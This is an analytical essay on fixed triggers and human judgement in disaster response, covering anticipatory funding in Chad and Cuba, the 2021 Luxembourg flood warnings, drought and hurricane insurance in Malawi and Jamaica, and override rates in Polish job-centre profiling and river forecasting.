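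The German Red Cross provided €100,000 for a pilot in Uganda and €50,000 for one in Togo, and the money was meant to last until 2018. To find suitable actions, the planners designed a game for disaster managers and residents in which some players represented the flood and penalised unrealistic ideas. Because the budgets were fixed, the planners intended to release more money when the forecast chance of disaster was higher, at a rate that would use up the fund by the end of the period. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues also suggest that thresholds could be strict at first and looser as the period runs out. This suits a budget with an end date, but a village with a 30% chance of flooding might then get help in the last year and not in the first.

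### Pre-agreed money, in two stages

The largest funder of anticipatory action is the Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF), a United Nations fund that otherwise pays mostly after a disaster. It supports plans called "frameworks", each for a particular country and hazard. The UN Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA) coordinates these frameworks, and each has a trigger, a list of actions, pre-arranged money and a plan for learning from the results. The head of OCHA, the Emergency Relief Coordinator, approves CERF's contribution, usually for an initial two years, as CERF (2025) explains in an update to its advisory group.

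Activation can then be quick. On 24 October 2025, CERF activated the Cuban framework for tropical cyclones within four minutes of the forecast reaching the trigger, and released $4 million. Hurricane Melissa made landfall in Cuba five days later.

For sudden disasters, CERF limits the cost of false alarms by splitting the trigger into a readiness stage and an action stage. In the readiness stage, CERF pays for preparations with a fixed time limit and reserves the rest of the money for the action stage, according to *Anticipatory action* (2022), an article by OCHA staff. If a storm turns away between the two stages, most of the money remains unspent. Droughts develop over months, so CERF releases money for different activities at different times, using the best forecast available at each point.

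Help can reach people late even when the money is released quickly. If there are only seven days to act, the transfer from CERF to an agency and then to its local partners can take too long, so the agency may have to advance the money itself. Some supplies also have to be in place before the trigger, and CERF's rules don't allow it to pay for them. An agency without its own reserves may then have to leave an otherwise good action out of its plan.

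CERF pays the pre-arranged money from the same pool that covers ordinary emergencies. This avoids leaving cash unused in quiet years but puts the fund at risk if many triggers are reached together. In November 2025 it had committed a total of $124.7 million to frameworks, of which $68.65 million remained available for future activations. It expected about $410 million in income that year, the lowest in a decade.

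El Niño makes it more likely that several frameworks will trigger at once, because it can cause drought in several countries in the same season. By early June 2026, five drought frameworks had triggered, in Chad, El Salvador, Guatemala, Honduras and Mauritania, according to a presentation by OCHA (2026). Their combined funding was $21 million, which CERF could afford. If the portfolio were much larger, a budget for the average year would be a poor guide to how much cash the fund needs.

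### The drought trigger in Chad

Chad's drought trigger shows how designers turn a vague danger into a rule. *Anticipatory action* describes the 2022 version, which had a forecast part and an observational part.

| | Forecast part | Observational part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it measures | Forecast of total rainfall over three months | Plant growth compared with normal |
| Period covered | July to September | April to August |
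| When the decision falls | Once a month, March to June | Once, in September |
| Threshold | 42.5% probability of below-average rain in at least 20% of the region | 80% of the long-term average |
| Expected frequency | About once in 4 years | Once in 4.8 years |

The forecast part gives four chances to release money before the main rains. The observational part can detect a drought that the forecast missed. By September it is much clearer whether the rains have failed, but farmers have lost some of their options.

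If "below average" means the driest third of past seasons, as it often does in seasonal forecasting, its normal probability is 33%. The 42.5% threshold for spending millions of dollars would then require only a moderate increase in risk. The designers may have arrived at this odd figure by tuning the threshold to how often they wanted to act. CERF intends its frameworks for shocks that occur about once every three to five years.

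The two parts together will trigger more often than either alone. If they were independent, at least one would trigger in about 41% of years, or once every two and a half years. If every season that met the observational threshold had also met the forecast threshold, the rate would stay at once every four years. A funder has to know which rate is closer, because the first implies 60% more activations.

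The framework that OCHA and its partners approved in March 2025 used a more severe definition of drought. Its forecast part required that at least 20% of the area was likely to have rainfall in the lowest 15% of the historical record. The long-term average share is 15%, because each place has rainfall in its own lowest 15% in about 15% of years. But dry years tend to affect large areas at once, so the share is often near zero and occasionally very high. The World Food Programme's *Anticipatory Action Activation Chad* (2026) reports that an updated forecast in spring 2026 put the share at up to 72.2%.

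The money was not released automatically. OCHA's data centre first validated the result, and national authorities took part in consultations before formal activation. WFP dates the confirmation of the first funding window to 5 May. Anticipation Hub's *From preparedness to activation* (2026), an article on a website that aid organisations use to share information about this work, puts the first activation on 30 April and the next on 9 May. The dates may refer to different steps. A few days make little difference before a rainy season that starts in June, but the same checks would use up much of the warning time before a cyclone.

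These checks also make it harder to say how binding the trigger is. Validation can catch a data error without reopening the decision to act. A consultation lets the authorities object, and an agency that depends on their cooperation might find it hard to proceed if they do. A framework should therefore state whether an objection stops the release of funds, and what happens if nobody replies.

CERF released $4.4 million of the $8 million it had set aside for the framework. WFP planned to give 170,472 people about $14.28 each per month in cash. It had begun preparing a few days before the formal activation. The partners also planned to repair water points and distribute seeds.

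### How much aid depends on these triggers

Anticipatory action has grown quickly. Organisations reported 47 activations in 2022, 98 in 2023 and 121 in 2024, according to the Anticipation Hub. In 2025 there were 146 activations in 54 countries, which released almost $120 million and reached 9.6 million people (Anticipation Hub, *Anticipatory action reached 9.6 million people in 2025*, 2026). The number of active frameworks rose from 154 to 262 in a year. The money released grew by only about 8%, more slowly than the number of activations, so the average activation released less money.

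These figures overstate how much aid is released automatically. Anticipation Hub's *Notes for Tables A1 A2 and A3* point out that the people reached include those who only received an early warning, whom some organisations do not count as direct beneficiaries. Some organisations also decide by expert judgement, without a fixed trigger. Development Initiatives' *Falling short?* found that budgets for such frameworks made up less than 1% of international humanitarian assistance in 2023, although earlier research had estimated that about 20% of responses between 2014 and 2017 dealt with crises that agencies could have anticipated.

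### The case for committing in advance

The 2011 famine in Somalia is probably the best argument for deciding before the emergency. Forecasters gave 11 months of early warning, including a specific famine warning three months ahead. During several months of urgent warnings, the UN's appeal for Somalia had only 47% of the money it requested. Within two months of the famine declaration, funding exceeded the original request, but by then the situation was so bad that the UN nearly doubled the appeal. Lieberman (2021) reports in *Early humanitarian action can save lives, money. But it comes with uncertainty* that nearly 260,000 people died of hunger between 2010 and 2012.

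The donors evidently had the money, since they paid once the famine was certain. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues cite several reasons for the delay: long debate over the best strategy, unease about paying for something that might not happen, the consequences of acting in vain, and nobody being responsible for acting on a warning. A funded plan with a trigger deals with all of these before the warning arrives, so donors can still argue for months about whether 40% is enough without delaying food aid.

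A trigger can settle whether to act, but agreeing on the strategy in advance can still be difficult. The OCHA article cites a study of anticipatory action in Somalia, which found that a trigger based on food insecurity did not make clear what to do, because several shocks could have caused the hunger. If conflict has closed the roads, for example, seed and water pumps may be the wrong response.

Hurricane Melissa provides a more direct comparison. CERF released $4 million for Haiti on 21 October 2025 and $4 million for Cuba on 24 October, both before the storm struck. CERF had no framework for Jamaica. OCHA's analysts recognised on 23 October that Melissa could be a historic storm for the island, five days before it made landfall there, but CERF approved $4 million for Jamaica only in response to the damage. The fund and the storm were the same, and there had been time to act. But Jamaica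 lacked the whole framework, including the agreed actions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of an automatic trigger.

A public rule can also limit political bargaining. Once a flood is coming, every district and agency has a reason to argue for a larger share of the money, and a government may prefer to downplay the danger. Before the season, nobody knows where the flood will be, so it is easier to agree on a rule that treats places alike. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that automatic funding takes some control over allocation away from donors, governments and aid organisations, but consider this necessary for forecasts to make a significant difference.

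Some of the bargaining will move to the design stage. When CERF decides where to support a framework, it considers, among other things, how much it has already given a country and whether other donors might contribute. Once the framework is in place, anyone who wants more frequent payments can argue for a lower threshold. But the proposed threshold would apply to future seasons as well as the present one, and others can check it against past forecasts.

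Commitment makes most sense for actions that do little harm if the forecast is wrong. Before the El Niño of 1998, farmers in southern Africa planted less because they expected a drought. The drought did not come, and they had given up part of their harvest. Cash given to a poor household, by contrast, still buys food in a normal year. In one estimate that Lieberman reports, a new borehole in Somalia cost about $75,000, while three months of emergency water deliveries to the same number of people cost $94,000. A borehole is clearly worthwhile even without a forecast. The usual reason for waiting for one is that there isn't enough money to build boreholes everywhere, so the forecast helps decide which places come first.

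### Early cash in Bangladesh

The evidence that acting early helps people is better than the evidence for automatic triggers. An evaluation by Pople and colleagues, led by the University of Oxford and the Centre for Disaster Protection, compared households in Bangladesh that received cash ahead of extreme flooding with households that did not. After three months, the recipients had higher food consumption, wellbeing and earning potential, according to the summary in *Anticipatory action*. The cash had also helped them change their behaviour to limit the damage. The effects were largest for the households that got the money earliest relative to the flood.

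The main comparison, between cash and no cash, shows that the payments helped, but cash given at any time might have produced some of the benefit. The finding on timing is more relevant to acting early, but it is weaker evidence if the agencies reached certain kinds of household first, since those households might have done better anyway. The OCHA article describes the evidence on the best timing as slim.

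Neither result shows that an automatic trigger works better than a human decision. A committee that released the same cash on the same day would have done just as much good. The case for the trigger also depends on a rule releasing money sooner, or at least more reliably, than people would. The Somali appeal and Hurricane Melissa support that claim, but they are individual cases. A proper test would compare the two ways of deciding across many forecasts and count the false alarms as well as the days saved.

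*The long road to acting ahead* (2026), a review of how early warning systems developed, finds that gaps in communication, local capacity, finance and political will kept warnings from reliably leading to action. An automatic trigger can help with finance and political will, but it does much less for a village with no phone signal or an agency with no staff nearby.

### Leaving the decision to a committee

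The Start Network made its decisions case by case within 72 hours, using forecasts from two universities, a survey of its members, an independent analysis of existing data and advice from a technical group. In July 2017, its anticipation fund supported flood and mudslide preparations that reached 26,864 people in Tajikistan.

Whether 72 hours is too long for a committee to decide depends on the hazard. That is about 3% of the time available after a drought forecast three months ahead, but it could be all of the time available after a cyclone warning. According to a WFP adviser interviewed by Lieberman, cash given four days before a flood in Bangladesh can cover two weeks of food. If the forecast arrived four days ahead and the committee took three days to decide, households would have one day to use the money, assuming it reached them at once.

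A committee has a clear advantage where there is too little data for a reliable trigger. It can combine a weak forecast with its members' knowledge of a place, and it doesn't need decades of disaster records to do so. In South Sudan, OCHA decided against a formal flood framework because there were no validated flood forecasts. CERF still released $15 million there in 2022, before the rainy season, after an analysis of the areas most at risk.

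Designers can run the Chad trigger over previous seasons and count how often it would have been right, but they cannot test a committee's judgement this way because its members already know what happened in those seasons. The network could instead record the forecast, each member's view and the reason for every decision, including decisions not to act. After enough alerts, it could estimate what a fixed trigger would have done with the same forecasts and whether the committee's judgement was worth the delay.

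## When a fixed threshold gives the wrong answer

Even a well-placed threshold will miss some floods, and a single miss is no reason to change the rule. A rule that measures the wrong thing or leaves out important evidence is more worrying, because it will fail again in the same way. The Luxembourg floods of July 2021 are a well-documented example. Two insurance cases, from Malawi and Jamaica, show what can happen when a formula determines whether a policy pays out.

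### Luxembourg, 7 to 15 July 2021

The floods inundated more than 6,500 homes and caused over €145 million in insured damage, more than any earlier disaster in Luxembourg. Da Costa and colleagues reconstructed the week from forecast archives, official bulletins and the government's internal review. Ministers and agency heads also gave an account to a parliamentary committee, recorded in the Chambre des Députés' *Procès-verbal de la réunion du 7 octobre 2021* (2021). The table combines the reconstruction with the committee testimony.

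| When | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 7 July | Some ensemble runs put more than 50 mm of rain over the Luxembourg area |
| 9 July | An index of extreme rainfall passes 0.5 |
| 10 July | EFAS begins to send notifications for rivers in the wider region |
| 11 July | The index reaches 0.8 |
| 12 July | The ensemble average exceeds the 99th percentile of the model's normal range |
| 13 July, 07:00 | Yellow rain warning for the next day |
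| 13 July, 14:30 | Yellow flood alert |
| 14 July, 07:00 | Orange rain warning |
| 14 July, 11:30 | Informal EFAS notification for the river Sauer |
| 14 July, 12:00 | Orange flood alert |
| 14 July, 17:15 | Red flood alert; officials decide not to activate the Crisis Unit |
| 14 July, about 22:00 | Further talks, after which the Prime Minister activates the unit |
| Midnight | The Crisis Unit meets for the first time |

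The study labels its times as UTC, but an opposition deputy quoted in the Chambre des Députés' *Procès-verbal de la réunion du 22 juillet 2021* (2021) gives the same clock times for several alerts as local time, which is two hours ahead of UTC in summer. The red alert that the study puts at 17:20 UTC therefore probably went out at about 17:20 local time.

The early signal came from the ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which Luxembourg's weather service, MeteoLux, could consult. The index in the table, the Extreme Forecast Index, compares the ensemble with the model's normal range of weather for that place and season:

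EFI = (2/π) × ∫₀¹ (p − F(p)) / √(p(1 − p)) dp

F(p) is the share of runs below the level that normal weather stays under with probability p. The index is 0 if the runs look like normal weather and 1 if every run is more extreme than anything in the model's climate.

The index is about 0.8 if, for example, all the runs lie evenly within the wettest 5% of the model's climate. Days that wet occur about once every twenty days, so an index of 0.8 doesn't mean an 80% chance of a flood. Da Costa and colleagues also calculated the index for a one-degree by one-degree box, roughly three times the area of Luxembourg. On 11 July, forecasters had good reason to expect unusually heavy rain in the region, but they could not know which valleys would flood. The forecast didn't justify an evacuation, but it did justify cheap precautions, such as checking staff rosters and telephoning riverside campsites.

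### One rain gauge for a whole country

The emergency plans did not use the ensemble to set the warning level. According to Da Costa and colleagues, MeteoLux compared a single forecast with fixed rainfall limits for one station, Luxembourg-Findel airport. The red limits were 80 mm in 24 hours and 45 mm in six hours. If the single forecast were 60 mm in 24 hours but 15 of 50 ensemble runs exceeded 80 mm, the rule would give an orange warning despite the 30% chance of a red-level event.

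On 14 July, Findel recorded 74.2 mm in 12 hours, more than on any day since observations began there in 1947. MeteoLux still issued no red warning. The rain could fall between the two limits: spread evenly, it amounts to 37.1 mm in six hours, which is below 45 mm, and if it then stops, the 24-hour total stays below 80 mm. Rainfall limits often follow a curve in which the limit rises as a power of the duration. Such a curve through the two red limits would give a 12-hour limit of 60 mm, well below what fell. (The plan also mentions duration-intensity curves, but the study gives red limits only for six and 24 hours.)

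Testing the 24-hour limit on the station's past daily totals would have revealed another problem. If 74.2 mm was a record, no calendar day in more than 70 years had reached 80 mm, so the limit would never have triggered. In the open review of Da Costa and colleagues, the referee Francesco Dottori took the record at Findel as a sign that the threshold "was not adequately set".

Findel was also a poor guide to the rest of the country. About 12 km away, at Godbrange, 105.8 mm fell in 24 hours, a national record and far above the red limit, but the plan did not recognise that station or use the agricultural administration's network of more than 35 stations. Within days of the flood, researchers provisionally concluded from 67 years of readings at two of that administration's stations that the event was exceptional, according to Chronicle.lu's *LIST Report Confirms "Exceptional" Nature of Recent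 Floods* (2021).

Da Costa and colleagues recommend adding those stations to the warning system. This would make the system more representative, but a gauge only measures rain that has already fallen, so the change would add hours of warning at best. To add days, the rule would have to use the ensemble forecast.

The single station doesn't fully explain the low warning level either. The study reports that forecast totals for Findel were within the orange range, yet the warning stayed yellow until the morning of 14 July. If the forecasts were already in that range on 13 July, MeteoLux could have issued an orange warning that day under the existing rule. On the evening of 13 July, a presenter on national television said that foreign services were talking about 100 litres per square metre (100 mm), but that Luxembourg was still at yellow.

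### Why there was no formal EFAS notification

From 10 July, EFAS issued notifications for the Rhine, Moselle, Ourthe and Rur, but no formal notification for Luxembourg. The older rule still applied, and it excluded Luxembourg's smaller rivers because their catchments were under 2,000 km², however strong the forecast was.

For larger rivers, the rule was hard to meet in time because it also required three consecutive forecasts and at least two days' notice. Suppose a flood began at 18:00 on 14 July and EFAS ran its forecasts at midnight and midday. The last three forecasts that could count were those from midday on 11 July, midnight that night, and midday on 12 July. If the probability was too low in the first of these, the river could no longer qualify for a formal notification, even if the flood later became almost certain.

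The environment minister, Carole Dieschbourg, told the committee that EFAS notifications covered only the large rivers and in no case indicated a potential danger. The director of the water administration called the informal EFAS notifications unreliable and said that his service had been faster and had predicted a higher level of danger. His service was faster for the Sauer, where it issued a yellow alert 21 hours before the EFAS notification arrived.

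This is a weak reason to ignore EFAS altogether, since its earlier notifications concerned the same weather system. A parliamentary text from the Chambre des Députés cites experts in the press as saying EFAS had warned of probable flooding as early as 9 July. The minister said the only notification for Luxembourg's territory came on 14 July. Both can be true if the earlier warnings were for rivers elsewhere.

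### The government's account

The government's main defence was that the forecasts were unclear. The interior minister, Taina Bofferding, said that the weather models had converged very late for Luxembourg and that most had underestimated the rain. The director of the water administration said the models pointed to heavy rain on 14 July, but its location within Luxembourg and its intensity were uncertain. He said that on 12 July both his service and MeteoLux considered it a normal weather disturbance. Rivers then rose above their highest recorded levels at 15 places.

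At the July meeting, the minister also pointed out that many earlier orange alerts had had no consequences. She recalled that some years before, people had been evacuated after a private forecaster's alert, but no flood came. False alarms like these are costly, which is a reason for caution about expensive measures.

But the models' late agreement is a poor reason to delay simple precautions, such as telephoning a campsite, that don't require certainty about which river will flood. An ensemble is useful precisely because it gives a probability before its runs agree.

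Members of the government also gave different impressions of how surprising the flood was. The Prime Minister said that no one could have predicted its extent. Gilles Roth, an opposition deputy and mayor, cited a press report in which a representative of the environment ministry said that they had not been surprised and had already issued warnings on Tuesday, 13 July. The ministry could have expected a flood without foreseeing its full extent, but that leaves open why the official level on Tuesday was only yellow.

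### The hours after the red alert

The red flood alert did not automatically activate the Crisis Unit. The committee heard that the Prime Minister could activate it only if the event required urgent decisions and national coordination. After the alert, the heads of the national crisis coordination body and the fire and rescue service discussed the situation and agreed not to activate the unit because they saw no urgent decision to take.

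According to the rescue service, rivers began to overflow at about 18:00. The study dates the start of flooding to the early hours of 14 July, but the rescue service recorded its first call-outs that afternoon and attributed them to surface water. After talks around 22:00, the two officials concluded that the flood might exceed the rescue service's capacity and that urgent decisions might be needed that night. The Prime Minister then activated the unit. Its first meeting was set for midnight so that members could collect information first.

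Almost five hours of the delay therefore came from a decision to wait after the forecast and river levels had led to a red alert. Preparing the meeting took about two more hours. Da Costa and colleagues blame a rigid sequence of steps, but the minutes suggest that the officials' judgement mattered at least as much. An earlier red alert would have started their discussion sooner, but they might still have waited if they saw no urgent decision to take.

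The Prime Minister was also able to activate the unit under the severe weather plan while the weather warning was still orange. The government's internal review justified this by citing a clause in the flood plan that assigns flash floods to the severe weather plan. The activation was an upward override if the severe weather plan required a red weather warning, but an ordinary use of the rules if the red flood alert was sufficient.

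Even a prompt decision would not have reached everyone. The rescue service and the coordination body agreed to send an alert through GouvAlert, the government's phone app, but someone forgot to activate it in time, and an expired security certificate then prevented delivery. Only about 15,000 people subscribed to the app. About 560 people were nevertheless evacuated, and the government reported no serious injuries.

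### What the Luxembourg documents can show

Da Costa and colleagues worked from public records and official documents, which they acknowledge do not capture informal decisions or internal discussions. They can therefore show what the rules allowed, but not whether a forecaster at MeteoLux wanted to issue a red warning and felt unable to. Da Costa writes in his article republished by the University of Reading that the services "most likely did as much as their mandates allowed". The director's account of 12 July suggests that they may not have wanted to do more at that point, but he testified after the event, when his agency was under criticism, so his account isn't conclusive either.

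In the open review, Alexander Fekete asked whether this was a threshold problem or one of observation or governance. The authors replied that by thresholds they meant the institutional points at which interpretation and responsibility shift. This use of the word is reasonable, but it covers problems with different remedies. A better rainfall limit would not make officials activate a Crisis Unit, and a rule requiring them to do so when the limit is reached would not help if the limit was out of reach.

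Another referee, Michael Szoenyi, noted that different procedures in neighbouring countries had not obviously produced better results. More than 180 people died in Germany. The flooding there was much more severe, so the death toll doesn't show that Germany's procedures were worse, but it gives little reason to think that copying them would have protected Luxembourg.

The study also examines only one flood. It does not count how often the index reached 0.8 without a flood following, so it is not enough to determine where Luxembourg should set a threshold based on that index. That would require testing the index on hindcasts that include weeks without floods.

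Luxembourg did not commission an external review. In January 2026, the University of Reading's *How Luxembourg flood warnings went without action* (2026) stated that the procedures and decision rules remained largely unchanged. But in May 2025 the government had presented a new crisis plan for severe weather and flooding, along with the new LU-Alert system, as a response to the lessons of 2021, according to Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Authorities Present Civil Security Measures* (2025). The study does not analyse changes made after 2024. Comparing the red limits, the recognised stations and the role of ensembles in the old and new plans would test the university's claim.

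### Malawi: a model with the wrong maize

African Risk Capacity, an agency of the African Union, insures governments against drought. Its software uses satellite rainfall data to estimate crop damage, the number of people affected and the cost of helping them. The insurer pays if the estimated cost exceeds an agreed level, so a government doesn't have to wait for a survey of the harvest.

Malawi bought drought insurance for the 2015–16 season for just under $5 million. The rains were poor, and in April 2016 the president declared a state of national disaster. About 6.5 million people needed food aid, but the model estimated that about 21,000 were affected, and the policy paid nothing at first.

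An investigation found that the model was based on a slower-maturing maize than most farmers had planted. Late rain may save slower-maturing maize that is still growing, but not a faster-maturing crop that has already failed. African Risk Capacity corrected the assumption and in November 2016 agreed to pay $8.1 million. The money arrived in January 2017, nine months after the declaration, and came to about $1.25 for each person in need.

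The insurer changed the model's input and left the payout threshold alone, so this was a forecast adjustment rather than an override. The error was easy to recognise once figures from the ground were available, because the two estimates differed by a factor of about 300. Asking farmers at planting time which maize they were growing would have been cheaper. By the time of the correction, Malawi depended on the insurer being willing to reopen a result that had favoured the insurer.

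### Jamaica: one bond and two hurricanes

Investors in a catastrophe bond earn interest but lose some or all of their money to the insured party if a disaster meets preset conditions. The World Bank issued a $150 million bond in 2024 that would pay Jamaica only if a hurricane's central air pressure was low enough within defined areas around the island. Low pressure usually means strong winds, and meteorologists can measure it long before anyone has counted the damaged houses.

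Hurricane Beryl passed close to Jamaica's south coast in July 2024 and damaged homes, crops and power lines. Its central pressure in the defined areas was not low enough to trigger a payment, so the country's catastrophe bond paid nothing. Nobody corrected the result, because the calculation was correct and the investors owed nothing. In October 2025, Hurricane Melissa struck the island with a much lower pressure, and the bond paid out in full.

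Insurers use the term basis risk for the possibility that a payment does not match the loss. Pressure is an imperfect proxy for damage, which also depends on rain, the storm's path and the strength of roofs. A storm can therefore do serious harm without triggering a payment.

This does not necessarily mean the bond failed in Beryl. Jamaica had other insurance for less extreme storms, and a looser condition would have made the bond more expensive. As an invented example, a 2% yearly chance of losing $150 million costs investors $3 million a year on average, while a 6% chance costs them $9 million. A government may sensibly choose the cheaper bond if it has other money for storms that only the looser condition would cover. In that case, it should test the trigger on past hurricanes before signing and say publicly which would have produced no payment.

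### Six kinds of failure and how to recognise them

| Failure | Sign | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong proxy | The measurement is accurate, but losses do not follow it | Stress on a maize variety that few farmers grew; air pressure as a measure of hurricane damage |
| Unrepresentative station | Nearby gauges cross the limit while the official one stays below it | Findel and Godbrange |
| All-or-nothing cut-off | A small difference in the measurement changes the whole response | A 24-hour rainfall total of 79 mm against a limit of 80 mm |
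| Evidence with no place in the rule | Staff see a strong signal for days, but it cannot change the official level | Ensemble forecasts in Luxembourg |
| Threshold unchanged after a model update | Alerts become much more or less frequent on the date of the update | A danger level calculated with the old model |
| Successive thresholds | Each step follows its own rule, but action comes late | Red alert, consultation, activation and first meeting |

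A case can belong in more than one row. Lowering the limit at Findel from 80 to 70 mm would have made a red warning possible on 14 July, but the gauge would still have been in the wrong place for a storm over the north of the country. Testing each repair separately on past cases is therefore worthwhile.

An all-or-nothing threshold is sometimes unavoidable, as when a barrier has to be either open or closed. Payments and preparations are easier to scale. For example, an insurer could pay 20% of the full amount for a moderate hurricane and increase the share to 100% for an extreme one. If the full amount stays the same, this costs more than paying only for extreme hurricanes, but a small measurement error no longer determines whether the insurer pays everything or nothing.

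A model update can make a fixed threshold wrong even when it improves the forecast. Suppose a river's true five-year flood is 500 cubic metres per second, but the old model puts every flow 20% too low, so the danger level is set at 400. If an update removes the error and staff leave the danger level at 400, the system will flag a five-year flood whenever the real flow reaches 400, which happens more often than once in five years. If the old model had instead been 20% too high, the danger level would be 600, and the updated system would miss real five-year floods. This second error is harder to notice because a year without warnings could simply have been dry. Staff can avoid both errors by running the new model over past years and recalculating the danger levels before it goes into service.

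Requiring several thresholds to be met in turn delays the response and can cause real emergencies to be missed. If three officials must all agree, and each independently recognises 80% of real emergencies, they will all agree in only 51% of them. Officials who see the same evidence will agree more often, but if they all make the same mistake, none of them will correct it. Da Costa and colleagues suggest allowing national coordination to begin before a red alert, based on signs such as rising rivers and agreement between agencies. In Luxembourg, the Crisis Unit could have met briefly at the midday orange flood alert and left the decision on evacuations until later.

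## How often people override, and how to count it

When a rule leaves out important evidence, the people on duty can sometimes override it. Nobody appears to have published an override rate (the share of decisions that staff overrode) for flood warning or humanitarian funding, although the usual assumption is that overrides are rare.

EFAS reports how many of its notifications matched a flood, and the Anticipation Hub counts activations. Neither figure shows how often someone held back after a forecast crossed the threshold, or acted when it hadn't. The Environment Agency's database of past warnings can't be used to calculate that rate either, because it doesn't include the forecasts behind the warnings.

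The claim that forecasters rarely override a threshold rests mostly on case studies and on research into other kinds of work. Luxembourg in 2021 was a single flood, and the officials who waited that evening were free to wait. There is also some evidence against the claim. In 2014 a researcher shadowed shifts at the Flood Forecasting Centre, run jointly by the Environment Agency and the Met Office, and wrote on a University of Reading blog that issuing a flood warning is a collaborative decision that does not depend on model output alone. If forecasters discuss each warning with the people who use it, they may often depart from the model, but there may be no fixed rule to count those departures against.

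### Fewer than 1 in 100 in Polish job centres

The best-known measured override rate comes from Poland, where job centres began using a scoring tool in 2014 to sort unemployed people into three profiles. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, describes the tool's 24 questions. The software answered eight of them, such as age, education and length of unemployment, from existing records. A counsellor covered the other 16 in an interview and ticked answers from fixed lists. The software then added up the points and compared the total with preset cut-offs to assign a profile.

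People in the second profile could apply for the widest range of help, while those in the third could get almost none. The cut-offs were therefore decision thresholds. A counsellor could override them by changing the profile, but had to type a justification.

Counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles, according to ministry figures from 2015. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article on the end of the scheme, puts the early rate at just under 1%. Another figure for the same tool, "below 4%", allows for a rate several times higher, though still low.

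Nearly half of the counsellors (49.3%) had changed a profile at least once. This is compatible with the low overall rate because each counsellor had many clients, with an average of 234 unemployed people per counsellor in 2014. If each counsellor profiled that many people once, a rate of 0.58% works out at about 1.4 changes per counsellor. If all counsellors had been equally likely to make a change, about 74% would have made at least one. The actual share was lower, which suggests that some counsellors changed profiles repeatedly and others never did, although uneven workloads could produce the same pattern. AlgorithmWatch also reports large differences between offices. In many areas the computer's result was effectively the decision, while in others it was one part of a broader assessment.

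Changing a profile took time that counsellors did not have. In December 2014 the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per question. If typing a justification took two minutes (an invented figure), a change would have made the task almost 40% longer. The ministry could also see every change, and a green-highlighted message reminded counsellors that the system recorded them all. AlgorithmWatch also mentions lack of time, as well as fear of repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned the decision.

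Unemployed people were poorly placed to ask for a correction. The ministry advised counsellors to conceal the questionnaire and its answer options from them. Some of those interviewed by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska did not know their profile, or even that the counsellor had profiled them. There was no procedure for appealing the result.

Overrides were rare even though many local job centres were dissatisfied with the tool. In an official evaluation, 44% of them called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% said that the system should change. A later article, *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022), describes staff who were critical of the algorithm but still reluctant to correct it. An office could also find profiling useless because it had so little help to distribute, so the survey is not evidence that the profiles were wrong.

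Nobody knows how many of the tool's classifications were wrong, so it is impossible to say whether the 0.58% that counsellors changed was too low. The designers set the cut-offs to put about 60% of people in the second profile and 20% in each of the others, without estimating anyone's chances of finding work. They later changed the targets to 70% and 15%. In practice, around 30% of people ended up in the third profile. The ministry expected the later change to affect the classification of more than 10% of unemployed people, over 17 times the share that counsellors changed one by one.

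### Why departures are common in other work

Doctors override their software much more often, dismissing a large share of the warnings it shows when a new prescription might interact badly with another drug. Sales planners regularly adjust the computer's forecast before anyone orders stock, though their changes don't always improve it.

Hydrologists do something similar. Pagano, Wood and colleagues (2014) note in *Challenges of operational river forecasting* that working forecasts often include anecdotal information and factors the model leaves out. So the English officer who always delayed the peak by a day was probably not unusual.

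| Work | What happens by default | How to depart | What needs explaining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Polish profiling | The computer's profile stands | Change it and type a justification | Only a change |
| Drug-safety alert | The prescription waits | Dismiss the alert, often with a click | Little, perhaps a reason from a list |
| Sales forecast | The computer's figure goes into the plan | Type a new figure | Depends on the firm |
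| River forecast | A forecaster prepares the final forecast | Edit it as part of the job | The final forecast, edited or not |

A doctor who dismisses a drug alert is keeping to a treatment she chose before the alert appeared. The Polish counsellor received the computer's decision first and had to change it. Both count as overrides, but dismissing an alert takes almost no effort, while changing the computer's decision takes effort and leaves a justification for others to inspect.

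Doctors are also right to dismiss many drug alerts. If one alert in ten concerns a real danger to the patient, a doctor who judged every alert perfectly would dismiss 90% of them. Dismissing all of them unread would produce a similar rate in the log, 100%, but would be much worse for patients.

River forecasters edit model output partly because they know things the model does not include. Pagano, Pappenberger and colleagues (2016), in *Automation and human expertise in operational river forecasting*, explain that short-range flood forecasting has traditionally been less automated than other kinds. Two reasons are that forecasters work with meteorologists and the operators of water systems, and that human effects on rivers are hard to model. If a dam operator phones to say she will open a gate at noon, a model without that information will forecast too little water downstream. The forecaster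 has to correct the error, and would find it harder to defend leaving it in than making the edit. Flash floods leave less time to consult others, and some services have automated those forecasts further.

These accounts describe practice but don't measure rates, and the four kinds of work differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the default. Staff training and managers' expectations also matter. *How Context Matters*, a 2025 preprint on the Polish tool, groups the influences on staff into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. A better test would keep the tool and the staff the same and change only the default. For example, half of the job centres could have shown the score as advice and left the profile blank, so that counsellors always had to choose one. If those counsellors had then departed from the score in 5% of cases instead of 0.58%, most of the difference would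 have been due to the default.

Forecasters can also edit a river forecast instead of overriding the warning rule, so a service that edits often may rarely override it.

### What a log leaves out

In Poland, too, counsellors could influence the result without changing the profile. One question, about why the person found it difficult to take up work, had 22 possible answers. Homelessness and a criminal record were not among them, although people repeatedly mentioned both. One counsellor described ticking "too much competition" for a homeless person if the only problem was lacking an address, and "lack of job-seeking skills and self-presentation" if the problem was hygiene. Another strategy was to make sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the automatic score.

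Conditional answers left counsellors just as much room for judgment. Someone might be willing to commute for more than an hour and a half, but only for good pay, and the counsellor had to decide quickly whether that counted as willingness. Counsellors sometimes skipped a question because they thought they knew the answer. An answer could carry up to eight points, so a single answer could move someone near a cut-off into another profile.

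Counsellors did much of this without trying to change the profile. A counsellor who has no box for homelessness must tick something, and may choose the closest answer without thinking about the profile. Another may choose the same answer because it leads to the profile she wants. Deliberate choices like hers put the share of profiles that reflected a counsellor's judgement above 0.58%, but nobody can calculate that share from the log because the software records the same tick in both cases.

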